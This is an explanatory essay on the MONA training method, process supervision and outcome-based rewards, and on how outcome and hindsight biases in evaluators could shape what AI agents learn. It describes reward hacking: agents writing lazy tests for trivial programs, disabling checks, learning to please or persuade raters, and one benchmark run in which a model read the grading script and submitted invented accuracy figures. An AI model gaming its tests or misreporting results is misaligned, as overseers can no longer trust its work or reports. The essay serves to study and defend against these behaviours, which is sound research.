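# Does rewarding foresight rather than outcomes import human evaluator biases into training?

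## How a model is rewarded for plans before their results are known

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a number, called the reward, after it acts and adjusting it to get higher rewards in future. The designer of the training chooses what the reward measures. One option is an outcome reward, which the designer computes from what happened after the system acted. Another is forward-looking approval, in which an overseer (a person, a group or another AI model) forecasts how much a step improves future prospects, and that forecast becomes the reward before anyone sees the step's later results.

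Some AI safety researchers favour forward-looking approval for future systems because a model can't increase its reward by rigging results that don't affect it. But training then depends on how well the overseer judges plans in advance, and people misjudge plans in systematic ways. If the reward reflects those errors, the model may learn them.

A manager faces much the same choice when an employee proposes opening a shop in a new town. The manager can grade the proposal today on its argument, or wait a year and grade it on the shop's profit. The profit provides real information, but it also reflects luck, and the employee has a year to improve the figures instead of the shop, say by booking next year's sales early. Nothing the employee does later can change a grade given today. But that grade is only as good as the manager's foresight, and an employee who writes persuasive proposals will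 get good grades whether or not the shops make money.

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay from the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, draws the same contrast for a machine that advises a business. An adviser trained on returns learns actions that look good in hindsight, while one trained to imitate the actions a supervisor endorses after evaluating them thoroughly in advance learns actions that look good in foresight. Ought points out that developers sometimes have little choice but to use the second method, because they can't wait decades for the result of a policy or a long-range forecast before training a model.

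### How ordinary training assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, the program is called an agent. It observes a state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state, sometimes with a reward. An episode is a full run of these steps, such as one game of chess or one software task in which the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and the return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Ordinary training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, so a reward can reinforce an action taken much earlier. This is desirable in chess, where a quiet move on turn 12 may earn nothing until the checkmate on turn 40.

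Most tasks people want AI systems to do have no clear winning result like checkmate, so developers have used human judgment instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pieces of text and use them to train a reward model, a second network that scores any text for quality. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest version treats each answer as a one-step episode. Raters judge answers without waiting to learn whether the advice worked, so this training already rewards foresight to a considerable extent.

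According to Lambert, the main innovation has since moved to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the work, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem. These are outcome rewards, and they arrive late when a task takes many steps, which causes problems.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It arises because the reward a designer writes down rarely matches what they intended, except in simple games. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of the same name, divides reward hacking into two kinds.

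In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot might earn it with a single reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief, because raters like agreement. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high return through several steps, at least two of which are needed to earn it. For example, an agent might first disable a check and later do what the check would have caught.

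Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because there are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one. Training can also lead the agent into situations no human has seen. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. Such surprises are welcome in Go because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward is imperfect, a baffling move that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the scoring, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

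### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The simplest way to understand it is to write down what each kind of training maximises when the agent picks an action aᵢ in state sᵢ. In ordinary reinforcement learning that is

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ]

or the reward now plus the expected later rewards, up to the end of the episode. E stands for an average over what might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much distant rewards count. Myopic optimization keeps only the first term:

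r(sᵢ, aᵢ)

This is the ordinary objective with γ set to 0. An agent under this training has no incentive to lay the groundwork for a later hack, because the later payoff never reaches the step that prepared it. Unfortunately the same goes for honest groundwork. Reading the documentation before writing a program earns nothing at the moment of reading. MONA therefore puts the foresight back from a different source:

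r^I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r^A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r^I is the instantaneous reward for the step, and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice the overseer may give one score that covers both. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer rewards each step that looks useful when the agent takes it. A step whose purpose the overseer cannot see receives no extra reward.

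If the forecast r^A exactly equalled the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, maximizing the MONA sum would lead to the same actions as maximizing the ordinary one, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find an optimal policy. But if a hack earns the highest measured reward, the optimal policy is to use the hack, and an overseer who perfectly forecast measured reward would approve the preparations for it. The protection comes from an overseer who instead forecasts whether the step helps with the task as the overseer understands it.

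For the same reason, the overseer may put any amount of effort into forecasting an action's consequences but must not base approval on the observed ones. If the overseer waits until the episode ends, sees a good result, and then gives the first step high approval for leading to it, the later reward reaches that step through the overseer, and the model is again rewarded for preparing a hack. In the extreme case, the overseer repeats the calculation that ordinary training would have made, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

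Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state and current rewards, but not later ones. Approval is one of the current rewards, so an agent can still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. This is a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Developers can also count rewards from the next few steps and use approval for the rest, which usually makes the agent more capable but leaves more room for multi-step hacks.

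### An agent that writes tests and then code

In one of the paper's experiments, the agent receives a programming problem in plain language, such as deciding whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles. In step one it writes ten tests, each a set of inputs with the correct answer. In step two it writes the program, and its reward is the share of those tests that the program passes. After step one, a rater, also a language model, scores the tests for whether they are valid and correct but, by design, not for how well they cover the problem.

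The agent could write ten correct tests in which every triangle is isosceles. A one-line program that always answers "True" passes all of them.

In an example with invented numbers, the rater gives the lazy tests and a thorough set the same score, 0.9, and that score counts for a tenth as much as the code reward, as it did in the experiment. The code then passes all of the lazy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training with γ = 1, the lazy tests lead to a return of 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09 and the thorough ones to 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79, so training reinforces lazy test-writing. Under MONA, the test-writing step receives 0.09 either way, so training does not push the agent towards the lazy tests.

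| Training scheme | What reinforces the tests | What reinforces the code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The rater's score, plus the share of tests the code later passes | The share of tests the code passes |
| Myopic, without approval | Nothing | The share of tests the code passes |
| MONA | The overseer's score, before any code exists | The share of tests the code passes |
| Approval after the result | The overseer's score, after seeing how the code did | The share of tests the code passes |

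These numbers don't push the agent towards thorough tests either. An overseer who asked whether the tests would expose a wrong program might give 0.9 to the thorough set and 0.3 to the lazy one, and MONA would then train the agent to be thorough. If the overseer mistook long files and tidy comments for good coverage, the agent would learn to produce those instead. An overseer who scored the tests only after watching the program pass them all could easily overrate the lazy set, because the project would seem to have gone perfectly.

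In the experiment, ordinary training produced weak tests and bad programs, while MONA produced better programs even though its measured reward was lower. Both methods still allowed a single-step hack, in which the agent looks at the tests in step two and writes a program that just outputs the expected answers.

### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

The idea predates MONA. *Approval directed agents* (2014), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's actions can be. At chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, whether or not they are. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the hypothetical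 Hugh more time, assistants, computers and "the benefit of hindsight", the last of which MONA forbids.

Christiano's example shows how a rater's later knowledge can do harm. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold, and rates the best action 1 and all others 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put 0.01, so Arthur drives, although a 1% risk of death may be far too high for the trip. Hugh's ratings always identify the best action correctly, but they teach Arthur to be reckless. Christiano suggests either giving the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew beforehand, or making the penalty for a collapse as large as the harm.

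Process supervision, a related approach, gives a model feedback on each step, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on primary-school mathematics. Without reward models, both gave similar rates of wrong final answers, 22.3% for process and 23.5% for outcome. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with a correct final answer, at least 12.4% contained faulty steps after reinforcement learning on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for a method that picked each step by its score from human-labelled data. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels for single steps in harder problems and found that a reward model trained on them picked out correct solutions better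 than one trained on final answers. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result only concerns how well the reward model judges them. The advantage of process supervision may also be smaller than it looked, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points to later successes in learning from outcomes alone.

Process supervision determines what is rewarded, and MONA also limits how far back a reward can reinforce earlier steps. A developer can score every step and still run ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores, but the agent then learns steps that look good and also set up high rewards later, like the lazy tests above. Farquhar and colleagues gave both of their agents the same step-by-step rewards, so the agents differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps. The distinction between process supervision and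 MONA is not perfectly sharp, since Uesato and colleagues had already treated each reasoning step as its own episode in one of their methods and argued that feedback on single actions removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described nearly the whole scheme in 2023 in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He wrote it after long discussion with Holden Karnofsky, who credited the idea mainly to Christiano. Byrnes asked whether we are training the AI to make proposals that look better to humans than they are. He answered "Yes we are", but accepted that this was less dangerous than an AI that learns to seize power. He worried more that the method might leave a very capable AI unable to do anything significant.

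### Whether current systems need it

Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA "probably unnecessary" for the systems of early 2025. They advise developers to watch for reward hacking instead and fix the reward when they find it. One drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it would have little chance of learning anything like AlphaGo's 37th move. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for systems whose reward hacks people can no longer detect, though it might be useful earlier where even a low rate of disguised failure is intolerable.

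Evidence since then fits that advice fairly well. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained with heavy reinforcement learning. A model with the same base but different later training exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. Reward hacking is therefore not rare in agents of this kind. Simple changes to the test environment removed 87.7% of exploits, but someone has to notice a hack before they can make such changes.

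### Two biases and three questions

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision, made on the same information, more highly when it happens to turn out well. For example, a manager might praise the plan for a new shop that did well because a rival burned down, but would have called the same plan careless if the rival had stayed open.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. For example, after a shop fails, its manager might believe they had expected it and blame an employee for missing signs that nobody could have read at the time.

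Both biases need a known result, which forward-looking approval withholds. That makes the method look like a cure, but a forecast can be wrong in its own ways. The question of whether it imports human biases into training therefore comes in three parts:

1. Which biases does withholding the result remove? An overseer who grades the fifth step of a task has usually seen how the first four went, so even here the answer may be only some of them. A program that computes profit has neither bias to begin with, though it does reward luck.
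2. Which biases remain, or enter because the overseer must now forecast? Random misjudgments may average out over many episodes. A steady preference for confident or familiar plans would not.
3. Would a trained model learn to exploit the biases that are left? A manager's weakness for polished proposals does limited harm while employees write them in good faith, and could do a great deal more once training rewards whatever the manager likes.

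## What theory predicts about errors in the two kinds of reward

A mistake in a reward does the most damage when it goes the same way every time. Let q stand for a plan's true quality, meaning how well it would do on average if people could carry it out many times from the same starting point. Both kinds of reward measure q, but with different errors:

outcome reward = q + luck + measurement error

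forward-looking approval = q + systematic error + noise

Luck is the difference between how the plan did this time and how it does on average, as when a fire at a rival's shop sends customers to the new one. Measurement error is the difference between the result the designer recorded and the result they cared about, as when the manager books next year's sales early. Systematic error shifts the overseer's forecasts for some kind of plan in the same direction every time, as a weakness for confident proposals would. Noise is variation without a pattern. For example, the same overseer might give the same proposal 60 points on Monday and 68 on Thursday.

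Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent slightly after each episode, in proportion to the reward. Good luck pushes the agent towards a plan in one episode, and bad luck pushes it away in another. Over thousands of episodes the effects of luck and noise nearly cancel, leaving the average reward for each kind of action in each kind of situation. With outcome rewards this average is q plus the average measurement error, and with approval it is q plus the systematic error.

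Luck cancels out only if it varies from episode to episode. If a developer trained an agent on 200 shops that all opened in the same boom year, the agent would learn plans that suit booms. Noise in ratings can fail to cancel in a similar way. Suppose a single AI rater adds a point to any plan with a numbered list. The habit may be arbitrary, but it affects every such plan, so it acts as a systematic error in training. If someone could predict an error from the plan itself, the agent can learn to exploit it.

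Systematic error does no harm when it is the same for every plan, because an overseer who overrates every plan by 15 points still ranks them correctly.

### Plans A and B

Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 50%, and the agent receives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One trial of each reveals very little, since B does at least as well as A 70% of the time. With n trials of each, the standard error of the observed gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

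√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = 0.7 / √n

The true gap of 0.1 is twice the standard error when √n is about 14, so the agent needs about 200 trials of each plan. For the same reason, poker players need many thousands of hands to tell skill from luck.

Suppose an overseer correctly forecasts 60 points for A but forecasts 65 for B, which is 15 too high. Without noise, the overseer prefers B every time. With noise of 10 points in each rating, the overseer sometimes prefers A by accident, but this happens less often with more data. The table shows the chance that B has the higher average, with ties settled by a coin toss.

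| Trials or ratings of each plan | Chance that outcomes favour B | Chance that approval favours B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 20 | 26% | 94% |
| 200 | 2% | Over 99.9% |

More data increase the learner's confidence in both columns, but in the right column that confidence is in the wrong answer. The agent then uses B, and its success stays 10 points lower than it could be for as long as it runs.

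Approval looks much better if the overseer's error is smaller. An overseer who overrates B by only 5 points gives it 55, which is still below A. With the same noise, about 32 ratings of each plan make the gap twice its standard error, compared with about 200 trials using outcomes. An overseer who overrates B by 15 points also needs 32 ratings to become equally sure, wrongly, that B is better. So approval can require much less data when plans differ by more than the overseer's systematic error. This matters most where results are slow or expensive, since opening 200 shops to compare two proposals is impractical. Outcomes are the better guide for close decisions with quick, trustworthy results.

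### Raters who have seen the result

In its simplest form, where a rater's score moves in proportion to the result, outcome bias mostly adds noise to training. Suppose the score is 70% the rater's own forecast and 30% the outcome, with success counted as 100 and failure as 0. If the rater correctly forecasts plan A at 60, a success scores 72 and a failure scores 42. This is unfair in any single case, because the decision was the same both times. But 60% of trials get the higher score and 40% the lower one, so the average is 60, which is the correct score.

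An outcome-biased rater can be more accurate on average than one who never sees results. If the outcome makes up 40% of each score given by the overseer who overrates B by 15 points, B's average score falls from 65 to 59, just below A's 60, and training favours A, the better plan. RLHS, a training method that shows raters simulated consequences before they score an answer, relies on this kind of correction. But a rigged result gets the same 40% weight, so an agent that makes a failure look like a success raises the overseer's score by 40 points. MONA is designed to remove that incentive.

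The luck does not average out if raters blame failures more than they credit successes. Suppose a risky plan succeeds 60% of the time, and a safe plan always produces a result worth 50. After a success, the rater moves a fifth of the way from the forecast of 60 towards 100 and gives 68. After a failure, the rater moves seven tenths of the way towards 0 and gives 18. The risky plan's average score is

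0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 18 = 48

The safe plan always turns out as expected and scores 50. Training therefore favours it, although the risky plan is worth 10 points more, and further episodes reinforce the mistake. In general, the risky plan loses (d − u) × p × (1 − p) × 100 points, where p is its chance of success, and d and u are the fractions by which the rater moves down after failures and up after successes. The loss is largest when a plan works half the time and zero when its outcome is certain. It hardly affects the choice between A and B, which are about equally risky.

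Uneven rewards of this sort can arise without any psychological bias. *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* (Stratton, 2026) describes managers whose performance only their current employer can observe. As a result, their pay rises a little after unexpectedly good work and falls a lot after unexpectedly bad work, so even managers who don't mind risk avoid risky actions.

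Forward-looking approval prevents this particular bias because the overseer scores the plan before it can fail. An overseer who fears failure could still score risky plans too low, which would also be a systematic error.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

So far this section has treated the errors as fixed, but an agent may also be able to change them. Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper formally explains why a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present rewards, including approval, but not later states or rewards. Farquhar and colleagues use a definition from earlier work on causal diagrams, in which an agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could earn the agent a higher reward. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to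 a reward that counts in training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect the rewards that count for it through every later state and reward. Under MONA, the action still affects later events, but those events can't affect any reward that counts for that action.

The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing at step one from winning trust that would raise its score at step five.

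The theorem is about incentives, and an agent can do things it has no incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent might take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step happened to score well by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. The theorem also holds no matter how bad the overseer's forecasts are, so it doesn't guarantee that the plans are good.

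A further result in the paper does connect approval with performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the reward a human expert would go on to collect after taking over immediately afterwards, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will finish the job. It can repeat this improvement at the next step, so it can do better than the expert, unlike an agent that only imitates the expert.

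This proof requires exact forecasts. If each forecast can be wrong by up to 1 point, the overseer might overrate a poor action and underrate the expert's action by a point each. The agent could then choose an action 2 points worse than the expert's. Over a 20-step task, the agent could in the worst case end up 40 points behind the expert. Small errors that all favour the same kind of step can add up to a large loss, even if no single score looks unreasonable.

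### Paying for actions or for results

Economists have long studied whether an employer should pay a worker for what the worker does or for how it turns out. In the standard model, the employer cannot see how hard the worker tries, only a result that depends on effort and chance. Paying for results encourages effort but exposes the worker to luck. Most workers dislike that risk, so the employer has to pay them extra to accept it.

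Holmström (1979) proved what economists now call the informativeness principle in *Moral hazard and observability*. Extra information can improve a worker's contract if and only if it reveals something about the worker's action that the result does not. Even very noisy information can help, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use. In one of his examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If the employer can find out whether the part that broke was one the repairman could have looked after, the pay should depend on that too.

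Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives an example of information that adds nothing. In it, good locks make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge the customer the same amount after any burglary, because the size of the loss gives no further information about the locks.

The informativeness principle is a serious objection to MONA. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that economists consider it the most robust result in this branch of economics. An overseer who ignores a plan's outcome discards information that no forecast had. Holmström concludes that pay should depend on information that arrives late, if it is valuable. He argues that companies in the 1990s let executives cash in their share options far too quickly, and that the waiting periods may still be too short.

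The economic model only partly fits a trained agent. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so the developer does not have to compensate the agent for risk. In the economic model, a worker who is indifferent to risk will choose the right level of effort if they receive the whole result, good or bad. A developer still needs enough episodes to average out luck, and extra information can reduce that number. Holmström recommends comparing workers who faced the same conditions, since this filters out the luck they share. Developers do something similar when they score a model's answer against its other answers to the same question.

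The bigger difference is that the worker in the 1979 model can choose only how hard to work. A worker who can also tamper with the measure needs a different contract. Holmström describes a worker with two activities, useful work e₁ and manipulation e₂. The employer values only e₁ but pays the worker a share α of the measured total, e₁ + e₂.

To see what this does to the best contract, suppose that an amount e of either activity costs the worker e²/2. The worker then does an amount α of each. The value of the useful work, minus the cost of both activities, is

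α − α²/2 − α²/2 = α − α²

The best share α is one half, so the employer should pay the worker only half the value of the results. If manipulation costs the worker a ninth as much, the worker does nine times as much of it at any given α, and the best share falls to one tenth.

The American bank Wells Fargo is an example of setting the share too high. It rewarded its branch managers strongly for selling more products to each customer, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. According to figures Holmström cites, these accounts brought in about $2.6 million, while the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. Averaging would not have corrected the sales figures, because the managers were producing the error on purpose.

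MONA gives later results no weight at all. On this reasoning, that makes sense when the agent could easily manipulate results and the overseer could not detect it. It is wasteful when manipulation is rare and developers can fix it, which agrees with the paper's advice for the systems of early 2025. But an agent can also manipulate approval. If persuading the overseer is easier than finding a better plan, strong training on approval will mostly produce persuasion.

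### Conforming to the evaluator's opinion

In Prat's model (*The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, 2005), seeing the consequences of an expert's action helps the employer, but seeing the action itself can do harm.

His numerical example can be told as a story about an adviser who predicts whether a new product will be a hit or a flop. Half of all products are hits, and half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a hit but can only guess when the product is a flop, while a bad adviser guesses every time. Advisers don't know which type they are, and each wants the company to think they are good.

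If the company learns only whether the prediction was right, the adviser does best by reporting their honest opinion, which is right five times out of eight. Now suppose the company also sees the prediction. Good advisers never mistake a hit for a flop, so predicting a flop is dangerous. If advisers were honest, the company would draw these conclusions:

| Prediction | Chance the adviser is good, if the product is a hit | Chance the adviser is good, if it is a flop |
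|---|---|---|
| Hit | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Flop | 0 | 1/2 |

Predicting a hit never makes an adviser look worse than predicting a flop and sometimes makes them look better, so an adviser who privately expects a flop predicts a hit anyway. In the best case for the company, all advisers make the same prediction, which is right half the time, and the company learns nothing about who is good.

Prat shows that only the fear of a visible failure limits this conformity. He concludes that an employer should not see an action before seeing its consequences. Forward-looking approval does the opposite, since the overseer scores the plan and never uses the result. Prat also mentions a 1992 finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund clients talk to managers about their strategies, while mutual fund clients mostly look at yearly returns. The finding is consistent with his model,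 though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that seeing the consequences of an expert's decisions can leave an employer worse off when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible may then neglect a rare but serious danger.

Prat's model fits a trained agent only loosely, because the agent has no career to protect. MONA also removes the closest equivalent to a career within an episode, because the agent cannot benefit later from making a good impression now. The model would apply more directly if the overseer scored each step by how clever the agent seemed instead of by how much the step would help.

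A manager who cares about today's share price is a closer match. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) show in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* that such managers may choose what the stock market favours even when their own better information suggests otherwise. This can persist even when a very large number of well-informed firms face a similar decision. Following the market's opinion also wastes more information than ordinary herding, in which firms that care only about profit copy one another.

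This can happen even if investors are perfectly rational, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose investors think there is a 70% chance that expanding at home is the right choice and a 30% chance that expanding abroad is. The manager has private research that is right 80% of the time. If the research favors expanding at home, the chance that this is the right choice rises to about 90%. If it favors expanding abroad, the chance that this is the right choice is only about 63%, because investors initially thought expanding at home was more likely to be right.

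If investors believed that managers followed their research, they would give a firm that expanded at home a 90% chance of success and one that went abroad a 63% chance. A manager whose research favoured going abroad would therefore get a higher share price by staying at home. Once all managers stay at home, their choices are right 70% of the time, compared with 80% if they followed their research. Investors understand this and give the firms a 70% chance of success, but they would still give a firm that went abroad only a 63% chance.

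An agent under forward-looking approval is in much the same position as the managers, since its reward is a present forecast by someone who may know less than it does. Its position is worse in one respect, because the investors in this example allow for the managers' conformity, but an overseer might not allow for the agent's. A reward model that developers train once and then leave unchanged cannot adjust when the agent starts to favour whatever the model scores highly.

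Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that when firms rely on supervisors' subjective evaluations, workers have an incentive to agree with the supervisor, even if they don't mind risk. The result doesn't depend on careers or share prices. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, gives a simple version. A boss wants to know some number but has only a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

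An employee who has no idea what the boss thinks should report honestly, because an accurate estimate is also the best guess at the boss's. But if the employee learns that the boss expects 80, reporting 80 earns more, even if the employee measured 100. An employee who knows the boss's figure exactly has no reason to measure anything. Prendergast finds that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest.

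This part of Prendergast's theory fits a trained agent best. Thousands of ratings reveal the overseer's opinions in great detail, and the agent does not need to understand them or intend to flatter anyone, because training reinforces whatever scored well. The theory fits worst on effort. Prendergast's firm uses incentives because workers find work unpleasant, a reason that does not apply to a model. But if checking a fact never changes the overseer's score, training does not reinforce checking it.

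A related problem arises when the overseer can reject every plan. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker about several projects and wants the best one to go ahead, but ignores the value of doing none of them. When doing none is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when another would be better for both. An agent that earned nothing for a rejected proposal would have a similar reason to offer the plan most likely to be approved.

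All these models depend on the evaluator being unable to check what the other side knows. A manager who could show investors the private research would have no need to hide its conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, though they warn that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An explanation the overseer can verify could bring the agent's knowledge into the reward, but one the overseer can't verify gives the agent another way to raise its score.

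## Judging decisions after the result is known

Once an overseer knows how a decision turned out, outcome bias can change the score directly, and hindsight bias can change it by changing how likely the overseer thinks that result was. Psychologists have studied both mainly by giving people the same story with different endings.

### One operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told students about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other.

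The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Since the students had the same information as the physician, including the 8% risk, the man's death gave them no new information about whether operating was sensible.

This was one of 15 cases in the first of five experiments:

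| Experiment | People | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for decisions, 3.4 for competence |
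| 5 | 111 | Whether to let a fellow student choose for them again | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

The rating effects are modest, about 3% to 17% of the width of the scale. But the design of the first four experiments probably made them smaller. Everyone saw both endings at different points in the questionnaire, and many people in the first experiment said they had simply repeated the rating they remembered.

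The gambles dealt with the suspicion that a physician might know something the story left out. In one of them, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he chose the gamble, people gave him an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings even depended on the result of the option he rejected. When he took the $200, people rated him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

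People showed outcome bias even when they thought outcomes should not affect their ratings. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight people whether they should have considered the outcome, and seven said no. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated successes higher. In the fourth experiment, the instructions explained that someone other than the physician performed the surgery, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey also discarded ratings from people who thought outcomes should count, and the bias remained.

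Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass story with 692 people online, after publishing their analysis plan (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

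Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here it was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.10 would mean that 78% of the time, a random person who read about the success gave a higher rating than one who read about the death. Aiyer and colleagues put the original effects for the same stories at 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the design changed.

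The larger effect may overstate what would happen with trained overseers. Participants had to answer a question about whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision, which drew attention to the result. Most also thought the outcome should count, with an average rating of about 4.3 out of 5 for this idea, so they were doing what they thought was right. Clearer instructions might have changed some of their ratings. The 44 people who said the outcome should probably or definitely not count still showed an effect of 0.64, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.21 and 1.08.

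Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiments can't show whether success raises ratings, death lowers them, or both. It is therefore unclear whether outcome bias would mostly add noise to training or would teach the agent to avoid risk.

A related claim about ethics is no longer well supported. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes change how ethical people consider a decision, especially when they can identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) repeated the second of that paper's five studies in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, and their main planned analysis did not confirm the result. Max Bazerman, who co-wrote both papers, said in February 2025 that he no longer stands by the 2010 claims. He wrote this on Many Co-Authors, a website about the origin of the data in such papers,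 and also reported that he never had the raw data. The 2010 paper therefore cannot be used as evidence of outcome bias, but the medical and gambling experiments do not depend on it.

### Remembering the past as predictable

Baron and Hershey gave people the probabilities so that hindsight bias could not affect the ratings. Overseers rarely have these probabilities, so they have to estimate how likely a plan was to work, and knowing the result distorts that estimate.

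*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) demonstrated this with short historical passages. One described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. It listed four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some readers got only the passage, while others also got a sentence saying that one of the four endings had happened. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending from the information in the passage.

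Readers rated whichever ending they had been told as more probable, even when it was false, and were largely unaware of doing so. In two further experiments, readers overestimated what they would have known without being told the ending, and what other people who weren't told it had known.

Another design tests people's memory of their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment of this kind with 15 possible outcomes for each trip. After three to six months, 84% of people showed hindsight bias for events they believed had happened.

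Two reviews of research on hindsight bias found effects of similar size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.35. They called this effect small and calculated that the bias might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the information. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect size of 0.39.

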